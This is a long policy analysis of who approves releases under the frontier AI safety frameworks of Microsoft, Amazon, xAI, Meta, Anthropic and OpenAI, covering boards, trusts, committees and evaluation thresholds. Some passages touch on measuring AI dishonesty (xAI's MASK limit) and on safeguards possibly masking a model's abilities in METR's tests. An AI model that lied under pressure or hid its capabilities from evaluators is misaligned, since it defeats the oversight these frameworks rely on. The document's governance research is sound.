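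The new rule on outside evaluators is one of the document's clearest assignments of authority. It prevents a product team from avoiding outside scrutiny by deciding that its model does not need any. The promise to publish all material revisions is also firmer and matches California's 30-day deadline.

Making deep assessments less frequent is a step back. Users may find new ways to get dangerous help from a model that Microsoft has not changed, and the old rule would have led to another deep assessment within six months. Microsoft still repeats the initial screening on that schedule, so it should notice large improvements in general ability. But the screening measures skills such as reasoning and tool use, and could miss a new technique that improves only a model's advice on weapons.

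In its change log, Microsoft describes this as "adjusting the cadence" to match emerging industry standards. Readers have to compare the two versions to learn that the change removed a fixed deadline. The log is still useful because it shows which subjects to compare.

Stelling and colleagues gave the 2025 version 90% for describing Microsoft's governance structure, again the highest score. They based this partly on the six-monthly discussions of the framework, which have since become annual.

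Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer must review any update to the company's framework before it is adopted. The review is most likely advisory, since the framework does not give her a veto or identify who approves the change. At Anthropic, the board must approve any new version of the framework, so outsiders know who would answer for a weaker one.

### Amazon's governance passage

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets one Critical Capability Threshold each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research. If a model reaches one, Amazon promises not to deploy it until appropriate safeguards are in place. Four bullet points then describe the company's internal governance.

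In the first step, the team running the evaluations must tell senior leadership about any result that exceeds a threshold. Its report goes to the senior vice president (SVP) in charge of the team that developed the model, the Chief Security Officer and Amazon's lawyers. The first two hold identifiable posts, so Amazon is more explicit about this step than Microsoft or Google DeepMind. Including the Chief Security Officer is also a good choice, because that officer does not run the team that wants to launch the model.

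In the second step, "Amazon's senior leadership" reviews the plan for reducing the risk and the methods for checking that it works, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. The report's three recipients seem to be members of senior leadership, but the framework does not state that they give this approval. The SVP might approve safeguards for a model that their own team built, or the decision might go to the CEO, whom the framework does not mention.

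Amazon's wording becomes vaguer at the release itself. Senior leadership reviews the report on the safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". Senior leadership probably makes that decision too, but the sentence assigns it only the review. Amazon deserves credit for its firm rule against deploying an unsafe model, but less for explaining who applies it. The 75% that Stelling and colleagues gave its release rules therefore looks generous.

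If the evaluation team concludes that a model is below every threshold, the framework does not require a report to senior leadership. It requires only that someone review the results "during launch processes", which it does not describe.

The first governance bullet incorporates the framework into Amazon's Responsible AI Governance Program so that the whole company can see the framework's expectations and whether teams meet them. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure published by the OECD, describes a central Responsible AI Governance team that works on policy and compliance with specialists elsewhere in Amazon. The specialists write "builder requirements" for the teams that build AI and assess those teams' progress. The report also describes staff training and procedures for escalating incidents. It does not describe the central team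 as having power to stop a launch, so the program appears to set and check requirements while business leaders keep authority over releases.

Amazon wrote this text before California's SB 53 and the EU Code existed, while Microsoft revised its own partly to take account of both. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether SB 53 requires more from Amazon, because that depends partly on how much computing power Amazon has used to train its models. Amazon does not disclose this figure for Nova Premier, according to the *Amazon Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

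### Who released Nova Premier

For example, Amazon launched Nova Premier in April 2025. That July, members of its Nova Responsible AI team published *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the model was "safe for public release".

Their evidence on biological weapons needed considerable interpretation. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 prompts about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. The model answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely refuse. The experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this limited test that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold.

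That is a reasonable basis for finding that the model was below the threshold, which a model reaches only if it gives a non-expert enough help to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. But the model also answered many questions it should have refused, and the evaluation does not identify who decided whether this was acceptable in a public product.

Amazon's cybersecurity teams found that the model met the requirements on cyberattacks. METR found that it had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but recommended repeating some tests without the safeguards, in case the safeguards were hiding the model's abilities. The evaluation describes the outside assessors as giving the "final assessment" of whether the model was safe and within the thresholds. But they could not have made the release decision, since METR looked only at automated research and Nemesys only at weapons.

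The evaluation does not mention the SVP, the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel or a go/no-go decision by senior leadership. This did not breach the framework, because Amazon has promised to publish information about its evaluations, not the names of those who approve a launch. Nova Premier, Amazon's most capable model at the time, was also below every threshold, so Amazon's most specific governance rule did not apply and the framework did not require a report to any of these people.

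Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it first gave Nova Premier to internal and external customers in a private trial lasting four to five weeks. It ran further evaluations between the trial and the general release. Amazon's framework mostly refers to public release and does not specify who may approve a private trial or what testing must come before one.

### A finding just below the threshold

A later model came closer to requiring the full procedure. Amazon launched Nova 2 Lite on December 2, 2025, according to its model card, and the evaluation followed in January. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys ran a study with nearly 800 participants to measure how much the model helped people plan attacks. The study found a meaningful improvement in the scientific and technical parts of planning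 a radiological attack, but concluded that the model was below the overall threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring.

Amazon deserves credit for acting on a result below the threshold and for publishing it. But the word "overall" matters, because the framework's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear), so enough help with radiological weapons alone should count. Still, better planning falls far short of the ability to reliably build and deploy such a weapon, and the finding may well be right. Whoever made that finding also determined that senior leadership did not have to approve the new safeguards. Krishna and colleagues attribute the decision to add them only to "we".

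The same evaluation shows how a threshold can shift as people apply it. The framework sets the cyber threshold at helping a "moderately skilled" attacker, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge. The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation at one point defines it as enabling a non-expert, which is harder for a model to do and so makes the rule more lenient for Amazon. Its conclusion refers to moderately skilled attackers again, so the slip probably did not affect the result. A person with clear responsibility for interpreting the thresholds might have caught it.

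### The test scenario

Microsoft's safety staff would have a good argument for delay if their tests could not rule out a high risk rating, which would apply if the new model gave meaningful help with a known biological weapon to someone with a general science education. The recommendation to deploy has to make the case that the risk is low or medium. Staff could argue that nobody had made that case, much as Anthropic's staff could have done under version 2.2 of its policy.

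The officers should also learn of the doubt, because Microsoft's evaluations must include a statement on the method's reliability and any concerns about the results. Screening takes place during training as well as before deployment, so the dispute might come up well before the last two weeks.

The product team's best chance would be to get the model rated medium, because the team could then rely on the ordinary program. The framework does not specify who assigns the rating. Even if the case reaches the Executive Officers, they may pass it to a delegate, who could have commercial responsibilities. Safety staff can report a concern anonymously, but nobody has to record why the decision-maker rejected their view.

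Amazon's staff would be in a weaker position at first, because an inconclusive result does not clearly exceed a threshold and need not go to the SVP or the Chief Security Officer. Unlike Google DeepMind, Amazon has no warning level below its thresholds. Its single biological threshold is also very high, so a model that might have reached it could already be extremely dangerous. The safety staff could appeal to a principle in the framework's appendix on security, "when in doubt, escalate", but that describes Amazon's culture and does not create a duty to report.

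If the evaluation team treated the doubt as a positive result, the two-week deadline would matter much less, because Amazon could not deploy the model until senior leadership had approved the safeguards, and both the Chief Security Officer and the lawyers would know about the problem. The most important decision at Amazon is therefore whether the evaluation team counts "cannot rule out" as exceeding the threshold. Amazon could remove most of the difficulty by adding a sentence to its framework that requires inconclusive results to be sent to the same three recipients.

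### The case for embedding

A company that embeds its framework in an existing program can build on what it already has. Microsoft reports that more than 3,000 engineers took part in workshops on the risks of AI agents, and that it wrote incident response plans for 13 topics in 2025. Its existing internal audit and board oversight also cover the framework. A new safety group at a smaller company would need years to build comparable routines.

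Existing expertise can also produce more precise commitments. Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for the security measures that protect its models, the highest score of the twelve companies, and credited it for nearly three pages of detail on controls such as encryption. Amazon could write those pages because its cloud business already used such controls. It had no comparable experience judging whether a model could help build a weapon, and its governance passage has four bullet points.

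Existing programs can also help employees raise concerns. People who already know how to report a privacy or security problem can use the same channel to report a dangerous model. Reviewers who regularly send products back for more work may find it easier to object to a launch than members of a committee that meets once a year would.

### The case against embedding

Routine reviews may prepare Microsoft poorly for a rare catastrophe. Most of its reviews concern how people will use a product, and about 30% of the sensitive-use cases came from staff building custom systems for customers. A frontier model's most dangerous ability may have nothing to do with its intended use, so Microsoft gives these models their own capability tests. But the final decision still goes to executives whose program also covers thousands of ordinary products.

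Shared responsibility can also make it harder to identify who should answer for a serious mistake. According to the Microsoft overview, "no one team or organization is solely responsible" for spreading responsible-AI practices at the company. That is a sensible way to improve habits across a huge company, but it would be a bad rule for approving a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Microsoft's framework wisely gives that decision to the Executive Officers. Amazon's reference to "senior leadership" provides less protection against unclear responsibility.

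The more serious objection is that the rules that matter may end up outside the framework. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* web page describes a "central pre-release oversight process" for checking that teams have dealt with risks. Amazon has "launch processes" and "builder requirements". The companies can revise these procedures without amending their frameworks. Microsoft promises to publish material revisions to its framework within 30 days, but that promise would not obviously apply if the company changed which office clears a medium-risk model.

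A company can embed its framework in a wider program without this kind of obscurity. Microsoft has published general requirements from its Responsible AI Standard, so it can evidently disclose internal rules without great harm. Such a framework could name the internal policy that governs each decision, give the job title of the person who makes it, and extend the promise to publish changes so that it covers those parts of the policy.

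## xAI and Meta: risk owners and senior decision-makers without names

xAI, which develops the Grok models, assigns people to manage its risks but does not specify who approves a release. Meta left that decision to an unnamed "leadership team" in 2025, then named two posts in April 2026. Both companies have replaced the documents on METR's list of December 2025, but only Meta's replacement makes the decision-maker easier to find.

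### Owning a risk and refusing a release

A risk owner is responsible for managing a particular risk. The owner of the biological-weapons risk, for example, might commission tests, improve filters and watch for misuse. None of these tasks gives the owner the right to refuse a release. If the filters were still failing a week before launch, the owner could ask for more time, but someone else could launch the model anyway.

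The EU Code gives risk ownership to executives who run the business, and they probably have some power over a launch. xAI does not specify how senior its risk owners are or who appoints them, so an owner could be a vice president or an engineer who maintains one filter.

### xAI's three texts

xAI's (2025) Risk Management Framework of August 20, published after the company missed its own deadline, made risk owners responsible for "proactively mitigating identified risks". On December 30, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) reissued the text as its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and declared that it complied with the statute. xAI (2026) then rewrote the framework using the EU Code's terms, effective June 30.

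| Question | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do risk owners do? | Reduce risks | Reduce risks, watch for incidents and audit how staff apply the framework | Reduce risks and watch for incidents |
| Who approves a release? | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| What must xAI do before a release? | "Balance various factors" and meet two numerical limits | The same, with a review of test results and safeguards | Determine that the risks are acceptable |
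| What must it do before internal use? | Blank | Review catastrophic risks before extensive use | Determine that the risks are acceptable |
| Who can shut a system down? | "We may" | "We may" | "We may" |

The December additions closely follow SB 53's items on internal governance, incidents and extensive internal use. The audits gave risk owners some authority over colleagues, though owners might have had to audit their own work. The June text replaces the audits with "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" and does not specify who conducts them. It presumably supersedes the December text, which has the same title. If both are in force, the owners must still conduct audits.

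The EU Code led xAI to make its firmest commitment. Under the June text, xAI "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The earlier texts had no such condition for development. But this wording does not identify who makes the determination, and the June text does not adopt the Code's four responsibilities.

xAI also dropped its two numerical limits in June. One required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed. Even so, a number restricts whoever applies it. The June text relies instead on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", which gives the unnamed decision-maker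 more freedom.

In all three versions, xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system if it determines that running it would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk. It is strange that shutdown remains optional after xAI has concluded that the added risk is unjustifiable. The June version is firmer about reporting to the authorities. The 2025 versions said xAI "may" notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, while the June version says it "will" send incident reports to the authorities when the law requires them.

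The June text leaves all seven decisions blank, so xAI gets the lowest grade for explicitness on each.

### What the SpaceX merger changed

xAI became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before the company sold shares to the public, describes the two businesses as already under common control. Elon Musk is SpaceX's CEO, chief technical officer and chairman. The filing expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale, enough to choose the whole board.

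The merger therefore probably left final authority with the same person. It also placed SpaceX's officers and directors above xAI's managers, so more people might now have a say in a release. None of them could easily overrule Musk, whether he wanted to launch a model or hold one back.

The June framework took effect almost five months after the merger but does not mention SpaceX. It describes only the practices of xAI LLC, and SpaceX soon stopped using the xAI name for the business. In July, a unit called SpaceXAI introduced Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX was buying (Peers, *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*). The framework has no rule on who approves a joint launch. In October, Musk announced that the unit would be renamed SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands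 SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

Grok's users now contract with SpaceXAI LLC, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). This may be xAI LLC under a new name, in which case the framework still applies to it. But readers should not have to guess which company made the promises, and xAI could settle this by naming the responsible company and its parent.

SpaceX already answers for xAI in other settings. It testified to the New York City Council about AI safety in October, after missing an earlier meeting and receiving a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026). MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX's first share-sale filing listed the AI laws of the EU, California and New York among xAI's regulatory risks.

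Staff departures made xAI's lines of responsibility even harder to follow. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a complaint from SOC Investment Group that SpaceX's filing left out a March post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". If any risk owners left, an outsider could not tell from the framework who had taken over.

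Another letter urged SpaceX to tell investors whether xAI would continue to develop frontier models. If so, the letter argued, xAI should have to publish a safety and governance plan. xAI had already published a framework, so the letter was evidently asking for something fuller. Neither company immediately responded, according to a WIRED report reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group.

### Meta names two posts

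Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, version 2 of its policy, divides the process into three stages:

1. **Anticipate.** Staff set out what they expect the model to do and how they plan to release it. They identify similar models for comparison and work out how such a model might contribute to a catastrophe.
2. **Evaluate and mitigate.** Staff test the model without safeguards. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign it a risk level of critical, high, or moderate or lower. Staff add safeguards and test those too.
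3. **Decide.** Staff assess the residual risk. The Chief AI Officer or the Director then asks for more testing, requires stronger safeguards or approves the model.

Under Meta's framework, findings at any stage "might prompt discussions" in a "centralized review process" involving "senior decision-makers". This wording, kept from Meta's first framework, adds little because it does not identify those people or specify which findings must reach them.

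The two named posts are an improvement on Meta's first framework (Meta, 2025), in which "a leadership team" approved releases and "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker. Readers could not tell whether these were the same people.

| Decision | Who makes it under Meta's version 2 |
|---|---|
| A threshold is reached | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
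| Safeguards suffice | The Chief AI Officer or the Director |
| Release outside the company | The Chief AI Officer or the Director in one passage; the Chief AI Officer in another |
| Use inside the company | Probably as for outside release, because Meta's definition of "deployment" can include internal use |
| A pause | Blank |
| An exception | Blank |
| A change to the framework | The Chief AI Officer and the Director confirm it |

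The framework contradicts itself on who can approve a release. The passage on the "decide" stage lets either officer approve a model, but a later passage on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Since the first passage refers readers to the second, the better reading is that the Director can demand more work but cannot approve a release alone. On either reading, the Chief AI Officer can approve a model without the Director's agreement. Meta could give the Director a veto by changing "or" to "and" in the first passage, so that both officers must approve.

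The Director also works under the Chief AI Officer's supervision. Meta created the Chief AI Officer post in June 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg combined the company's AI work into one organisation and appointed Alexandr Wang, former CEO of the data-labelling company Scale AI (Fortune (2025)). Whoever holds that post has strong reasons to want Meta's models released. The Director does much of the monitoring but lacks the independence from the business that the EU Code's presumed allocation calls for.

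The complaints procedure Meta is developing has a similar weakness. Employees will be able to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, and Meta promises explicit protection from retaliation. But all reports will go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director as well as the company's internal governance function, so an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous model would be reporting it partly to that officer. Under Anthropic's policy, complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer go to a board member.

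### Did Meta stop promising to stop?

Meta's 2025 framework labelled its critical level "Stop development" and its high level "Do not release". The new labels are "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". The rules changed less than the labels. Under both versions, Meta may proceed once safeguards have reduced the risk to a moderate level, and may not develop a critical model further until then. The old text was clearer in one respect, because it expressly required Meta to pause development while investigating.

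Meta also lowered the threshold for reaching these levels. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack or other catastrophe that Meta had identified. Now a model is high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to one, and critical if its continued development could. More models should therefore need safeguards, so it matters more who judges those safeguards.

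That choice matters most when Meta publishes a model's weights, which can't be undone. Meta tests these models more rigorously because outsiders could retrain them to remove safeguards, but its framework doesn't require an additional approver for their release.

### The test scenario

The June text of xAI's framework requires the company to leave a margin of safety when it judges whether a risk is acceptable. Safety staff could reasonably argue that a biological test leaves no such margin if it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. They would have no identifiable person to take this argument to. The risk owner might agree, but the framework does not let that person refuse the release. The product team could propose giving the full model only to trusted customers, which the framework lists as one way to reduce risk.

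xAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments, though not who accepted the risk or why. The staff's best hope would be to reach Musk, and the framework gives them no assured way to do so.

Meta's staff would know that they had to persuade the two officers who jointly assign the model's rating. They would first need to get the model rated high, because Meta would then need "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards worked before any outside release. The framework has no rule for disagreements between the two officers. If they settled on "moderate or lower", Meta would consider the model safe for broad deployment without specific safeguards against biological misuse.

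Meta's safety staff would be better off if the doubt were about hacking, because Meta has a rule for that case. It provisionally rates a model high if the model solves at least 75% of the simple challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each. Meta then will not deploy the model as planned until harder tests are complete, so the two-week deadline doesn't matter. Meta has no equivalent rule for biology, and adding one could help its safety staff a great deal.

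Even a high rating might not delay the launch for long. As an example of acceptable safeguards, Meta cites a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the questions in a biological-weapons test, and at least 40% when users try to defeat the safeguards. The product team could present those scores as sufficient, although the safeguards might fail on 60% of the questions under attack. Meta may demand higher scores from a more capable model, but the officers would again decide whether to do so.

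### Short chains of command and short documents

Small teams and short chains of command have advantages, though neither company argues for them in its framework. A warning passes through fewer people, and a single executive can withdraw a model within hours, while a large committee may take longer and leave nobody feeling responsible. But these advantages depend on the executive hearing the warning and being willing to act on it, and a short chain contains fewer people who can object. A short chain is also the easiest to publish, since one job title may be enough.

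xAI's own argument in 2025 was about flexibility and speed. It contrasted AI with fields such as aerospace engineering, because a developer cannot anticipate everything the public will do with a model. It also argued that watching people use Grok on X, its social media platform, helped it find and fix problems quickly. The June text omits the comparison with aerospace, by which time xAI belonged to a rocket company.

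Meta emphasises disclosure. In its new Safety & Preparedness Reports, it plans to explain its deployment decisions and admit where its tests fell short. According to the framework, the reports will also describe the internal process used to recommend each model. If Meta does this well, the reports could clear up the contradiction over who approves a release.

xAI has made no public commitment about who decides, but it may still have an internal procedure. The only two sentences under "Governance" in its June text refer to internal structures that may include a detailed release checklist and a named approver. The EU's AI Office may have a fuller version of the text, and xAI reserved the right in its 2025 texts to withhold information for reasons of security and intellectual property.

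A regulator or director can find out more by asking xAI for the approval record of the latest Grok model. The record should show who accepted the risk, what evidence that person saw and who else could have refused approval. If xAI can produce it, adding the approver's job title to its framework would take very little work.

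## What boards can do, and how they find out

When one or two executives approve a release, the board of directors is usually the last body inside the company that can stop it. Directors can overrule or dismiss a CEO, but they can act only on what they know. The companies' published documents differ in the powers they give directors and in how reliably directors would learn of problems.

### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

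| Power | What directors can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | Learn what management has decided | The model may already be in use |
| Asking for information | Demand documents and explanations | Directors have to know what to ask for |
| Being consulted | Give their view before the decision | Management can ignore it |
| Approving | Stop a decision by withholding consent | It covers only the decisions that the rules list |
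| Reversing | Cancel or change a decision on their own initiative | Directors have to hear of it in time |

The power to reverse decisions ranks highest because it covers even those that nobody thought to list. Requiring the directors' approval may still protect a company better in practice, since a release must wait until they answer.

The next table shows which of these powers each company's published documents give directors over a particular release. It leaves out the general authority that every board has under company law.

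| Company | Highest power over a release | Related powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reversing | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require information and halt a release |
| Anthropic | Approving, if comparisons with competitors play a major role; otherwise being told afterwards | The board approves policy changes; the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can request outside reviews |
| Google DeepMind | None specified | The AGI Futures Council makes recommendations to the board |
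| Microsoft | None specified | General board oversight and internal audit cover the framework |
| Amazon | None specified | None specified |
| xAI | None specified | None specified |
| Meta | None specified | None specified |

### Anthropic's directors now hear later

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, required the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to share a decision to deploy with the board and the LTBT before going ahead. Directors had no right to refuse, and the policy set no waiting period, but a director who objected could at least have called the CEO before the launch.

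Under version 3.4, the two officers share their decision only after approving a Risk Report, and they need not notify the board of a release between reports. The entry for version 3.0 in Anthropic's change log describes a "comprehensive rewrite" but does not mention the removal of advance notice. Restoring it would take very little effort, because the officers would only have to send the same papers a few days earlier.

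The board and the LTBT must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. This is the only veto over a release that the policy gives the LTBT. A veto is sensible here because executives under commercial pressure may too easily accept the argument that other companies are doing it too.

The board must approve policy changes, so the CEO and the RSO cannot drop a requirement on their own, but both have ties to the board. CEO Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

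The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, lists the committee's members in October as Vas Narasimhan, the CEO of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither works for Anthropic, so the committee would be a good first place to send a safety dispute. But the Responsible Scaling Policy never mentions the committee and sends everything to "the Board", which includes Anthropic's CEO.

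### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

The LTBT is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It holds a single special share (Class T) that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, with a second and a third to follow as time passed or the company met certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now elects four of seven.

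The trust has five seats, one of them empty as of late October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies the four trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. They are well placed to judge whether management is honest and careful, but they would need outside help to judge a disputed biological test.

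Version 3.2 of the policy, in April 2026, gave the LTBT the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, which Anthropic must then carry out, in public or in private. The trust approves the choice of reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic must also commission a full review whenever a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. The RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT can each decide that a report leaves out too much, so management cannot block that finding. The policy says that "we" decide whether a model is highly capable, without specifying who that is.

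These reviews come too late to affect most releases. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the LTBT, and asks for comments within 30 days. The trustees might therefore wait 37 days for an outside opinion on a decision the two officers have already made. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

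The trust influences Anthropic mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's filing expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust additional powers, but these are less secure than the Class T share because the board can amend the policy after merely consulting the trust. The trustees could respond to an amendment by replacing directors, but that is a drastic way to defend a right to choose reviewers.

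As a separate safeguard, Anthropic's charter required the company to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This notice would give the trustees time to act through the directors they elect. The post describes the charter as of early October, before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

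### What the public offering changed

Anthropic's offering in November 2026 left the trust with its four board seats and strengthened the founders' position. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the founders have a single share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. Public investors split the remaining 49.9% and cannot outvote the founders as long as the founders act together. The trust is therefore the only body outside the founding group that can change who sits on the board.

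The trust's majority is thin. It chooses four of the seven directors, but one of those choices needs an additional approval, so it may be able to fill only three seats on its own. In early October, one of the four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the CEO could usually break a tie, so a trust that is slow to fill a seat can return control to the person it is supposed to check.

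The founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date, so on paper the trust's position improves over time. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that carry votes only on a limited set of matters. If he is right, the trust needs employees' support in a serious conflict with the founders, and it may not have that support.

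The trust's independence also depends on how its trustees are chosen. They serve one-year terms, can be reappointed without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having only independent directors on that committee, and the company has used the exemption to include Daniela Amodei. She cannot refuse a new trustee, but her seat gives management advance notice of who it will be. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called choosing five people to make such decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

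Investors who read only the prospectus might not learn who approves a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns approval to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in most cases.

### OpenAI's committee can halt a release

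OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest published power over releases at any of the seven companies. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can review decisions and require information from leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

The SSC's authority also rests on commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured from OpenAI when it converted its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California, and Delaware issued a statement that it did not object. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business. The SSC stayed with the foundation and can require measures up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

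The agreements also require the business's own directors, on safety and security matters, to disregard shareholders' financial interests and consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

The SSC consists of part-time board members. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the foundation's board and has the right to observe meetings of the business's board. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

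The best available evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information "prior to final review", and had met no pushback. His account suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release, although the framework does not require it to. It would help to know which models were delayed and what the committee was worried about.

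The power to halt one release is also easier to use than the power to dismiss a CEO. OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety. Even so, a director who watched those events would hesitate to threaten dismissal over a two-week delay. The events also show that staff may side with a popular CEO, so it matters if Anthropic's employees can help overrule its trust.

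### How well OpenAI keeps the agreements

In September 2026, advocates from two groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode, published a review of OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments under the name Not For Private Gain (2026). They rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumably compliant on eight. They judged three potentially breached and one partly kept, and left the other three open. Many of the ratings are presumptions because OpenAI has published so little. The advocates are not neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but their ratings are more generous than that view might suggest.

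The advocates' most convincing complaint is about staff. The business must give the foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the advocates found no public evidence that anyone works full time on helping the SSC oversee the business. The foundation had hired people to make grants but still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Part-time directors without their own staff have to rely on the managers they oversee to explain a model's risks. OpenAI may have provided staff without announcing it, and if so, it could settle the question by publishing how many there are.

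Another complaint is that the boards overlap. At the time of the review, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the business's board, and the agreements required OpenAI to add a second foundation-only director by late October. The review treats this as unresolved. OpenAI appears to have met the deadline that month, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board with only a non-voting observer role at the business. Most of the foundation's directors still serve on both boards.

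The advocates have weaker evidence when they suggest that the Hugging Face incident casts doubt on whether the business put its mission first. Monitoring could have been poor because directors cared more about revenue, or because they knew nothing about the tests. The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

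The limits of the SSC's power are also unclear. Under the agreements, the committee was to receive a contractual right to approve the business's actions on "safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets that phrase. The phrase might cover internal testing, where the Hugging Face incident began, or only releases. The Preparedness Framework does not resolve this because it predates the restructuring. It refers to "the Board", although OpenAI now has two, and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI could use the rewrite announced in August to specify which decisions each board can reverse.

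The third board is that of OpenAI's Irish company. Its published powers rank little higher than being informed on the five-step scale. The Irish directors may have stronger rights under Irish company law or in the full version of the legal framework. If they can refuse to offer a model in the EU, OpenAI should publish that so the AI Office knows someone in Europe has that power.

### Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Meta

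Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board has no stated role in approving models. The AGI Futures Council can raise long-term questions with the directors, but it can only make recommendations. Its advice could shape the board's concerns over several years, but it is much less likely to affect a launch that the Launch Review forum is already considering, because no published rule requires the forum's disputes to go to the council or the board. If one of the unnamed bodies that review the lab's annual self-assessment is a board committee, directors may learn of a breach that way, up to a year later.

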